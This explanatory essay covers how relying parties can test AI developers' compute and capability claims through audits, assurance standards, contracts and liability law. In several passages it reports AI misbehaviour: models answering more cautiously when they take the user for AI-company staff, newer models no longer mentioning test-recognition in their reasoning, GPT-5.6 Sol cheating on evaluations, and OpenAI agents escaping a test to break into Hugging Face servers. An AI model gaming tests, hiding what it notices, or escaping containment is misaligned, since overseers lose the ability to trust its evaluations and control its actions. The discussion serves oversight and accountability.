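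The engineers succeeded without reading Volkswagen's code because they measured the same quantity inside and outside the test. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes a similar comparison for language models by researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory. They kept the tasks the same and changed who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Reasoning that never mentions a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not notice one.

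The comparison with cars does not hold for rare and dangerous abilities. A diesel car emits nitrogen oxides on every journey, so anyone with an analyser can measure them. A model may serve millions of customers without any of them asking for help making a new weapon, and those conversations cannot show that it would be unable to help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, but about different claims, because sampling can show whether a model behaves the same in use as in tests, while someone still has to test for abilities that ordinary users never call on.

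Tests still provide some useful evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, because a model that misbehaves openly is easier to catch. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If a report on next year's model shows less misbehaviour, a relying party therefore needs to know what the developer changed in training before treating the result as good news.

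### What a relying party can ask for

The most valuable thing to request is replication by outsiders who do their own elicitation, because rerunning the developer's harness would repeat its faults. If full replication would take too long, an outsider can review the unpublished evidence and ask questions about it. METR (2026) did this for an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This does not mean the conclusion was false, but a relying party with only Anthropic's report would not have known that the support was weak.

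The relying party should next request raw transcripts, which record everything the model saw and did in each attempt. OpenAI found the faulty memory settings and Cursor found the copied fixes by examining individual attempts, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on spotting cheating in such attempts. In each case, the score alone looked plausible. The relying party should choose which transcripts to read and include failures, because a run that ends in a refusal or a software error is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. Transcripts of weapons tests may be too dangerous to give to a customer or an insurer, who would then have to appoint a vetted specialist to read them.

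A safety margin allows for the difference between the developer's test result and the best result somebody else could get. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. If better settings could triple that rate, as they tripled the puzzle score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the relying party should plan for 9%. This is only a rough guide, since better elicitation can also let a model do a task it previously could not do at all. Scores at several budgets are more informative. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has not found the model's limit. If it levelled off well before that point, a claim of inability is easier to believe, at least for that harness.

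Negative claims, which say that a model cannot do something, also need an expiry date because they can become outdated even if the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI's July experiment made a statement about GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzle-solving out of date without changing the model. Tests can become outdated too, as when OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to other developers and withdrew the recommendation within months. A contract could have a negative claim expire after six months, or sooner if the developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or learns of a method that raises its scores.

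To meet these conditions, Brenner could replace "our model cannot do this" with a statement that the final version of the model, with its refusals removed by extra training, failed all 300 attempts at the task in September 2026, using Brenner's best harness and up to ten million tokens per attempt. Brenner would add that scores on easier versions of the task stopped improving at three million tokens, that an outside laboratory had no successes in another 100 attempts with its own harness, and that Brenner will repeat the test by March 2027 or after any further training. A regulator could conclude that the success rate under Brenner's conditions is probably no more than about 1%, and that one independent effort to get a better result failed. If Brenner can't supply this much evidence, the regulator can assume that the model has the capability and ask what prevents people from using it.

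## Deciding how much an auditor's report is worth

Few insurers or hospitals have staff who could reconcile 75 days of chip-hours or read thousands of test transcripts. An auditor can do this work once and give everyone else a conclusion. The relying party then has to decide how far to trust the report, which is often written by an auditor the developer chose and paid.

### What counts as assurance

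*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the general international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts, so it would cover a declaration of training compute. The IAASB writes its standards for accountants, but other practitioners may use them if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control.

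An assurance engagement involves three parties. The responsible party is accountable for the facts. Here, that is Brenner AI, the fictional developer that declared 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The practitioner gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users, such as a regulator and Brenner's customers, rely on that conclusion.

The practitioner also needs criteria for judging the figure. The IAASB wants these to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and users must be able to read them. The European Commission's guidelines on counting compute would probably qualify, but "industry best practice" would not, because nobody can look it up. Capability claims are harder to assess, since no agreed rules define when a model "cannot" help build a weapon. A practitioner could still give assurance on a narrower statement, for example that Brenner ran the tests it describes and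 published every result.

The practitioner must have enough evidence, of good enough quality, to support the conclusion, and must not ignore evidence that contradicts it. If Brenner's records show 30 days of training and the cloud provider's show 75, the practitioner has to find out why they differ.

Much of what companies call an audit would not meet this definition. Under agreed-upon procedures, the client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner reports the results without drawing a conclusion. The statement "We compared the declared chip-hours with the invoices Brenner gave us and found no differences" may be true even if Brenner withheld some invoices. Consulting is not assurance either, because the consultant generally works only for the client's benefit.

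### The letter the developer signs

Before finishing, the practitioner must ask the developer for a letter of written representations. In the letter, Brenner would confirm that it had handed over all the relevant information it knew of and had measured all its compute by the stated rules.

Ireland's audit regulator publishes a national version of ISA 580, the international standard on letters in which a company's management confirms what it has told its financial auditor (IAASA, 2022). An auditor must obtain these letters but may not treat them as sufficient evidence on their own, because they come from the same people as the declarations they confirm. If Brenner is willing to declare only half its training tokens, it's probably also willing to sign a letter saying it declared them all.

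The letter is still necessary because no better evidence exists for some facts. No cloud provider, for instance, can confirm that Brenner rented nothing elsewhere. A signature also makes a particular person responsible, and someone who kept quiet in a meeting may hesitate to sign. If Brenner refuses to sign, the practitioner has to reconsider how far to trust its other statements and whether a clean conclusion is still possible.

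It also matters who signs the letter, and the IAASB tells practitioners to consider whether that person is likely to know the facts. The manager who approves Brenner's cloud invoices is more likely to know about its chip rentals than its head of communications. If a relying party receives only a letter from Brenner's chief executive, the letter just repeats the company's own declaration.

### Two opinions on one compute figure

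Brenner's 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pre-training. If Brenner claimed that this figure followed the Commission's guidelines, a practitioner would have to disagree, because the total under the guidelines is 10.6 × 10^24. Suppose that Brenner also trains a smaller model, Brenner Mini, and declares that its training used 6 × 10^24 FLOP under the guidelines, all on one provider's chips between 1 March and 31 May 2026.

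A practitioner can offer limited or reasonable assurance on that figure. The conclusion of a limited engagement might read:

> Based on the work described above, we found nothing to make us believe that Brenner's figure of 6 × 10^24 FLOP for Brenner Mini departs materially from the Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

A reasonable engagement would end with a positive statement:

> In our opinion, Brenner's figure of 6 × 10^24 FLOP for Brenner Mini complies in all material respects with the Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

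In a limited assurance report, the practitioner states only that they found no problem, which means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly they looked. The IAASB therefore requires the report to summarise the work done and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. Reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee either. The practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level", which the standard does not express as a percentage.

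The IAASB has not written procedures for compute figures, but a practitioner who applied its general requirements might work as follows.

| Question | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| How did Brenner produce the figure? | Ask staff to explain the process | Also examine the controls over the process and, if the opinion depends on them, test whether they work |
| Did Brenner count everything? | Compare its list of activities with the guidelines | Trace every large job on the cluster to a model and a purpose |
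| Are the chips and dates right? | Compare them with invoices from Brenner | Obtain usage records directly from the provider |
| Are the model's size and token count plausible? | Recalculate the total with both compute formulas | Also inspect the weights and data records, and replay part of the run |
| Did Brenner use other providers? | Ask, and obtain a signed statement | Also search Brenner's accounts for payments to other cloud companies |
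| What if something looks wrong? | Investigate until the doubt is resolved | Reassess the risks and change the plan |

Both opinions contain the word "material". An error is material if it could change what the intended users decide. If a regulator only wants to know whether Brenner Mini is above 10^25 FLOP, the declared figure could be 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP too low without changing the answer. If Brenner had declared 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, an understatement of just over 2% would be material.

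Customers have to worry about the opposite error, an overstated figure. A customer who trains the model further takes on a provider's duties once that training passes a limit, and the limit depends on the original figure. If Brenner overstated that figure, a customer could pass the true limit without knowing. The IAASB's list of what a report must contain does not include the size of error the practitioner treated as material, or its direction, so users should ask about both.

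### Scope, dates and exclusions

If Brenner reworded its first declaration to "pre-training took 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP", a practitioner could give it a clean opinion with reasonable assurance, even though the model would still be above the threshold. The first thing to read in a report is therefore the exact statement it covers, and the second is the criteria.

The worth of a report also depends on its date. The IAASB does not require practitioners to do any further work after dating the report. If Brenner runs another round of reinforcement learning in September, an opinion from June does not cover it, even though the extra compute counts towards the model's total.

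Exclusions often appear in the conclusion itself. A practitioner that could not get enough evidence has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. A qualified conclusion contains the words "except for", and the exception may be the part that matters most. For example, "except for chips rented through resellers, whose records we could not obtain" would leave open whether Brenner did most of its training on those chips. An adverse conclusion is worse for Brenner, because it means the practitioner has found the declaration materially wrong.

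The report should also identify whom it is for, because criteria chosen to help Brenner's board decide on a budget may not suit a regulator. Readers can also check whether the terms changed during the engagement. The IAASB forbids practitioners to accept a change without reasonable justification or to disregard what they had already found, so Brenner could not switch to a limited engagement just after the practitioner discovered a missing month.

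Practitioners may cite ISAE 3000 as the standard they followed only if they have complied with all of it. Those who write "informed by ISAE 3000" are not claiming full compliance.

Reports on AI models seldom follow this format, but readers can ask the same questions about them. METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, opened its June 2026 report with a note on independence, disclosing that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report. METR still published evidence that the model often cheated, so the approval requirement did not keep out everything unfavorable to OpenAI. But readers cannot know what else METR might have written without that requirement.

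### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an approved auditor each year to measure their emissions for the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment in which they and the regulator tested an alternative.

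The researchers randomly chose 233 of the experiment's 473 plants and put them under new rules. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was nearly worthless. Auditors working under it reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Out of 100 plants, 93 would have received a clean report, and at least 52 of those would have been over the limit. A clean report should therefore have lowered a reader's estimate of the chance of a violation from 59% to 56% at best.

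Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. That result covers several pollutants, but if it applied equally to particulates, the same 100 plants would receive only about ten false clean reports. A clean report would then lower the chance of a violation to about 20%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

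Because the researchers changed several things at once, the overall result doesn't show how much each change contributed. The plan would also be harder to carry out in AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions in a short visit, whereas an auditor of a training run needs weeks of cooperation, and there may be too few qualified auditors to assign them at random. Repeat checks seem the easiest part to copy. A second team could recalculate a few declared totals each year from the original records, and every auditor would know that its own work might be checked.

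### Wirecard's bank balances

An auditor can also go wrong by accepting evidence from the wrong source. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, refused to sign off its 2019 accounts. Wirecard claimed to have about €1.9 billion in trust accounts at two Philippine banks. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents confirming the balances were forged.

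EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had failed to ask a Singapore bank directly about up to €1 billion that Wirecard supposedly held there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and an outside trustee. EY said the fraud was elaborate, involved several parties around the world and might have escaped even a thorough audit. That is a reasonable defence for missing well-made forgeries, but if the newspaper was right, it doesn't explain why EY went three years without asking the bank.

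HSBC made much the same mistake when it accepted a forged terminal certificate from Hin Leong. Brenner's auditor should therefore write to the cloud provider's head office, using contact details it found itself, and have the usage records sent directly back. If Brenner forwards the records or supplies the name of an account manager, the auditor has no more independent evidence than HSBC had. A relying party can usually tell whether the evidence is independent by asking who sent the auditor the records.

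### Levels of assurance for AI developers

The accounting standards assume that the practitioner can get the evidence it needs, but AI developers have usually decided for themselves what outsiders may see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers grant access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

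Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 and calls for independent audits of leading developers. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Fortune (2026) describes it as some outside testing with limited access.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company.
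- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These levels do not correspond to accountants' limited and reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance describes how small the risk of a wrong conclusion is, and the statement being checked can be very narrow. An AAL also depends on how much of the company the auditor examined. An auditor could therefore give reasonable assurance on a single compute figure well before anyone reaches AAL-3, provided the developer and its cloud provider open their records, but this would not show whether the company is safe.

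The researchers' list of what auditors may need to see includes how the company allocates its compute, which would help with this kind of figure. They also want conclusions to depend on stated conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. If the June opinion on Brenner Mini had included a condition that Brenner not train the model further, it would have lapsed when the September training began.

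To protect auditors' independence, they propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for an urgent search for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Given what happened in Gujarat, this seems the most important proposal. Finally, they would set up an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.

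Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI models, contributed to the paper. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim, but several work for organisations that would gain business if the paper's proposals were adopted. Those organisations would also have to meet the proposed standards.

### State laws, the White House Accord and a federal bill

Illinois, which will require annual audits from 2028, is still the only US state to have imposed audits on frontier developers. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also has rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results. The law's other main duties mostly concern catastrophic risk, so anyone relying on an Illinois audit should not assume that the auditor has recalculated a model's training compute.

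California's AB 1405 creates a state registry and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, while SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on the Illinois and California bills, makes an optimistic comparison with financial auditing. It cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, as proof that fraud can destroy an auditor, but the case equally shows that a famous auditor can approve false accounts.

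Six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026. CNA reports that they met officials on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

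The auditors will thus start work up to a month before the standards have to exist. They can use the time to learn how the company operates, but they cannot give an opinion on whether it meets the standards until those are written. If each company writes its own standards, the auditors will also have to judge whether those standards are complete and neutral enough to serve as criteria.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could both keep the same promise with very different assessments. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman, the firm she runs, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to buy it.

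Her description of the gap is still persuasive, and she concedes that assurance professionals may lack the technical knowledge to assess a model. Her remedy, accreditation, is less convincing. Gujarat's regulator had approved the auditors who reported false readings, and EY had every licence it needed. Accreditation keeps out unqualified auditors, but it does not change who chooses the auditor or where the evidence comes from.

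The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, a former head of responsible AI strategy at Meta who now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would be proved right if a law paid for finding problems but let companies ignore them.

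### The first outsiders inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

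In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its safeguards in use. METR and Redwood had not verified this, so OpenAI's statement is the only evidence readers have of the fixes.

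On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to the company's own staff's, after Anthropic had promised the same.

### The dispute over three dismissals

In early October, before OpenAI had finished negotiating with its assessors, news emerged that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

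Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as writing that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni denied leaking intellectual property, and that the researchers' open letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.

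OpenAI disputes this account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's 9 October statement, which said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, but did not say what the breach was. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

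Outsiders cannot tell whose account is true, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never saw the reasons in writing. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outside commentators believe the researchers, though this may reflect OpenAI's reputation more than knowledge of the facts. Whichever account is true, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR may say less in interviews. An auditor who hears no concerns will then find it harder to tell whether any exist.

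### The agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access, depending on the task, to saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible. OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) give further details.

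| Assessor | Task | Time | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI approves which staff the team may talk to, and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not announced | Covers one run, which is less than METR had proposed |
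| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

All four are called "independent assessors," but their assignments are four different kinds of work by the accountants' definitions. Apollo's comes closest to assurance, because it will test four specific claims, such as that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and publish its conclusions and their limits. Goodfire's looks more like consulting, a view thezvi shares, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

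An unusual rule in Apollo's contract bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings. But an auditor normally checks a company's written representations against what it learns from others, whereas here the company may have to confirm what an employee said before the auditor can publish it. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. It may do the same for redactions, which the METR and Redwood researchers could not do, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

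Critics compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also quotes Korbak, who called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company has the final say on too much of the investigation for it to be truly independent. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

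OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims. Standards are indeed lacking, but they were also lacking in September, when Altman made his pledge. It would also help to apply the rule that accountants may not accept an assurance engagement if they expect the client's restrictions to prevent them from reaching a conclusion.

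Full access would bring a different risk. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to talk to people more than they need documents, because a million files are as useless as none. But he warned that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could reduce this risk without restricting access by rotating the assessors and letting someone else choose and pay them.

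The most informative pages of Apollo's two forthcoming reports may be those that list the questions it could not assess and the statements OpenAI declined to confirm. A long list would weaken even a favourable conclusion. None of the four assessments is evidence for a training-compute figure, because OpenAI has not asked any of the assessors to check one.

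## Who bears the loss when a declaration is false

An auditor's report makes a false declaration less likely to go unnoticed, but it does not determine who bears the loss if one does. The parties to a contract can agree on that in advance. Everyone else depends on courts, which seldom award money for a careless statement, or on public authorities, whose fines may be smaller than what the developer gained.

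### What a contract can promise

Suppose a hospital group pays Brenner €2 million a year for a model that drafts prescriptions. Brenner declared that the model almost never gets a dose wrong, but this turns out to be false. The group spends €3 million replacing the model, and a patient who received the wrong dose sues the group and wins €1 million.

A warranty is a promise that a statement is true. If the statement is false, Brenner has to compensate the hospital for its own €3 million loss, even if Brenner believed the statement. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, typically from other people's claims, so it would cover the patient's €1 million. Shippers give carriers a similar guarantee about the details on a bill of lading.

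A warranty usually covers the facts on the day the parties sign, so the hospital also needs a clause requiring Brenner to update its declaration when the facts change. Audit rights let the hospital examine Brenner's records, and a right of suspension lets it stop using and paying for the model while it investigates.

The hospital may still recover very little. Technology contracts commonly cap liability, often at one year's fees, which would reduce the €4 million to €2 million. If Brenner then goes bankrupt and its ordinary creditors receive 10% of what it owes them, the hospital gets €200,000.

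| Clause | If the declarant cannot pay | If the harm falls on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Worth a share of whatever secured lenders leave | Pays the relying party for its own losses, and outsiders nothing |
| Indemnity | The same | Helps only outsiders who can sue the relying party |
| Duty to update | Still useful if the declarant obeys it | May give enough warning to prevent the harm |
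| Audit rights | Still useful while the records exist | May reveal the danger, but someone has to act on it |
| Suspension | Keeps its full value | Stops further use or training, but not copies held elsewhere |

The relying party can protect itself against Brenner's bankruptcy by having someone else back the promise. Brenner's parent company could guarantee it, or an insurer could cover it, though insurers generally exclude the customer's own deliberate lies. A bank could also issue a standby letter of credit, agreeing to pay the hospital if the hospital presents a particular document, such as an auditor's certificate that the declaration was wrong. As with any letter of credit, the bank would not take part in disputes about the model.

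If Brenner declares 6 × 10^24 FLOP to its cloud provider and uses twice as much, it still pays for every chip-hour, so the provider has lost nothing and could recover little or no money for breach of warranty. The contract could set a fixed payment for each false declaration, but English courts refuse to enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. For declarations of compute, clauses that produce evidence or stop the work are therefore more useful than clauses that promise compensation.

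### Clauses for a cloud contract

Brenner expects its smaller model, Brenner Mini, to take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A contract with its cloud provider might contain these clauses, which a lawyer would have to adapt to the governing law:

1. The Customer declares that Brenner Mini's training compute will not exceed 7 × 10^24 FLOP, counted under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 and including work on other providers' chips.
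2. The Customer warrants that this declaration is correct and complete today and on the date of each update, whether or not the Customer is to blame for an error.
3. The Customer will correct the declaration within three working days of having reason to expect a higher total, and in any case before the total passes 7 × 10^24 FLOP.
4. The Provider will keep its usage, power and traffic records for five years. The Customer agrees that the Provider may send them directly to the regulator, insurer and auditor named in Schedule 1.
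5. If those records conflict with the declaration, an auditor chosen by the Provider may inspect the Customer's training records. The Customer pays for the inspection if the declared total was more than 5% too low.
6. If the Customer does not explain the conflict within two working days, the Provider may suspend the job after allowing time to save a checkpoint.
7. The Customer will compensate the Provider for claims and investigations that a false declaration causes. No cap on liability applies if the Customer knew that the declaration was false.
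8. The Provider keeps these rights even if it had doubts about the declaration when it signed.
9. The insurer named in Schedule 1 may enforce clause 2 against the Customer.

Brenner would probably object most to clause 6. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, 8,192 idle chips cost about $393,000 a day. Brenner would want compensation for a suspension without good grounds, and the provider may be reluctant to stop the work of such a large customer. Clause 4 is more dependable because it requires no difficult decision from the provider, which only has to send the records when one of the named parties asks. That party can then decide what to do about them.

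Clause 9 gives rights to a company that did not sign the contract. English law has allowed this since 1999 if the contract says so. Without such a clause, the insurer would have to persuade a court that Brenner owed it a duty of care.

### When an outsider can sue over a careless statement

Courts have been reluctant to recognise such a duty since *Ultramares v Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified a balance sheet that put the net worth of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, at about $1 million. The company was insolvent, and somebody there had falsified the books. The accountants supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. Ultramares lent money relying on one of the copies and lost it when Stern collapsed.

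New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court ordered a new trial on fraud, because someone who certifies a figure without genuinely believing it may be committing fraud, and a jury may infer that lack of belief from gross carelessness.

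English law became somewhat more generous in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay its bills, and had its own bank ask Easipower's bank, Heller. Heller replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business, but added that the sums were larger than it usually saw. Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. Hedley Byrne still lost, because Heller had given its answer "without responsibility".

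The Lords restricted this duty in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, and then took it over. It alleged that Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when the company had lost more than £400,000. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty because they had prepared their report to help shareholders supervise the company's management, not to guide investors. A speaker normally owes the duty only if they know that the statement will reach a particular person or group, for a particular type of decision, and that the recipient will probably rely on it.

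An insurer that finds Brenner's compute figure on a website is in much the same position as Caparo. It would have a better claim if it had written to Brenner, explained that it would use the figure to price a policy, and received a reply without a disclaimer. English courts can disregard an unreasonable disclaimer, but an insurer would be unwise to count on that. The law varies among American states, and many allow claims from a limited group that the speaker meant to guide. An insurer that wants to rely on an auditor's report should ask the auditor to name it as an intended user.

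Cardozo's argument seems stronger for auditors than for developers. An auditor earns a modest fee for checking someone else's records, and unlimited liability might drive away the few people qualified to audit AI companies. Brenner describes its own training run and publishes the figure because it wants people to believe it. Courts nevertheless apply similar limits to both. These limits apply to financial loss, so a patient the model physically injures may have a claim on other grounds.

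### When the relying party should have known better

A party that relies on a false statement does not usually lose its legal claim just because it could have checked the statement. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor overstated his practice's income and offered the buyer papers that would have revealed the truth. The buyer barely looked at them. The English Court of Appeal still let him cancel the purchase, because a person who makes a false statement cannot complain that the other side believed it.

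A party that relies on a declaration after noticing a problem with it has difficulty claiming that it was deceived, and in a negligence case its own carelessness can reduce the damages or defeat the claim. English courts do not reduce damages for the relying party's carelessness if the statement was deliberately false. The House of Lords confirmed this in 2002, in a case about a bank that had paid against a backdated bill of lading.

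A warranty can protect even a buyer who doubts the seller's claims. CBS agreed to buy a group of magazines from the publisher Ziff-Davis, which warranted that the magazines' accounts were accurate. CBS's accountants then reported errors, which Ziff-Davis disputed. The companies completed the sale on the understanding that neither gave up its rights. In 1990 New York's highest court let CBS sue for breach of warranty, reasoning that CBS had paid for the promise whether or not it believed the figures. Two years later, in *Galli v Metz*, a federal appeals court limited this protection. If the seller itself discloses the truth before the sale and the buyer completes it without reserving its rights, the buyer may have given up the claim.

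Clause 8 of the cloud contract reserves the provider's rights for this reason, but it protects the provider only against Brenner. A regulator applying a "reason to know" standard would not care what the two companies had agreed, so the provider should still ask Brenner in writing about any discrepancy and keep the answer.

### Public penalties for false statements

Private lawsuits leave most of the public without compensation, so much of developers' incentive to be truthful has to come from public penalties. Under California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Both bans exempt a statement only if it was made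 in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement is not exempt.

California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones are also banned from misleading people about catastrophic risk. A false compute figure does not violate the law's bans on misleading statements unless it also misleads people about that risk or about compliance with the developer's framework. But a large developer that hides a model above 10^26 operations will probably also fail to publish the documents the law requires for it, which carries the same fine.

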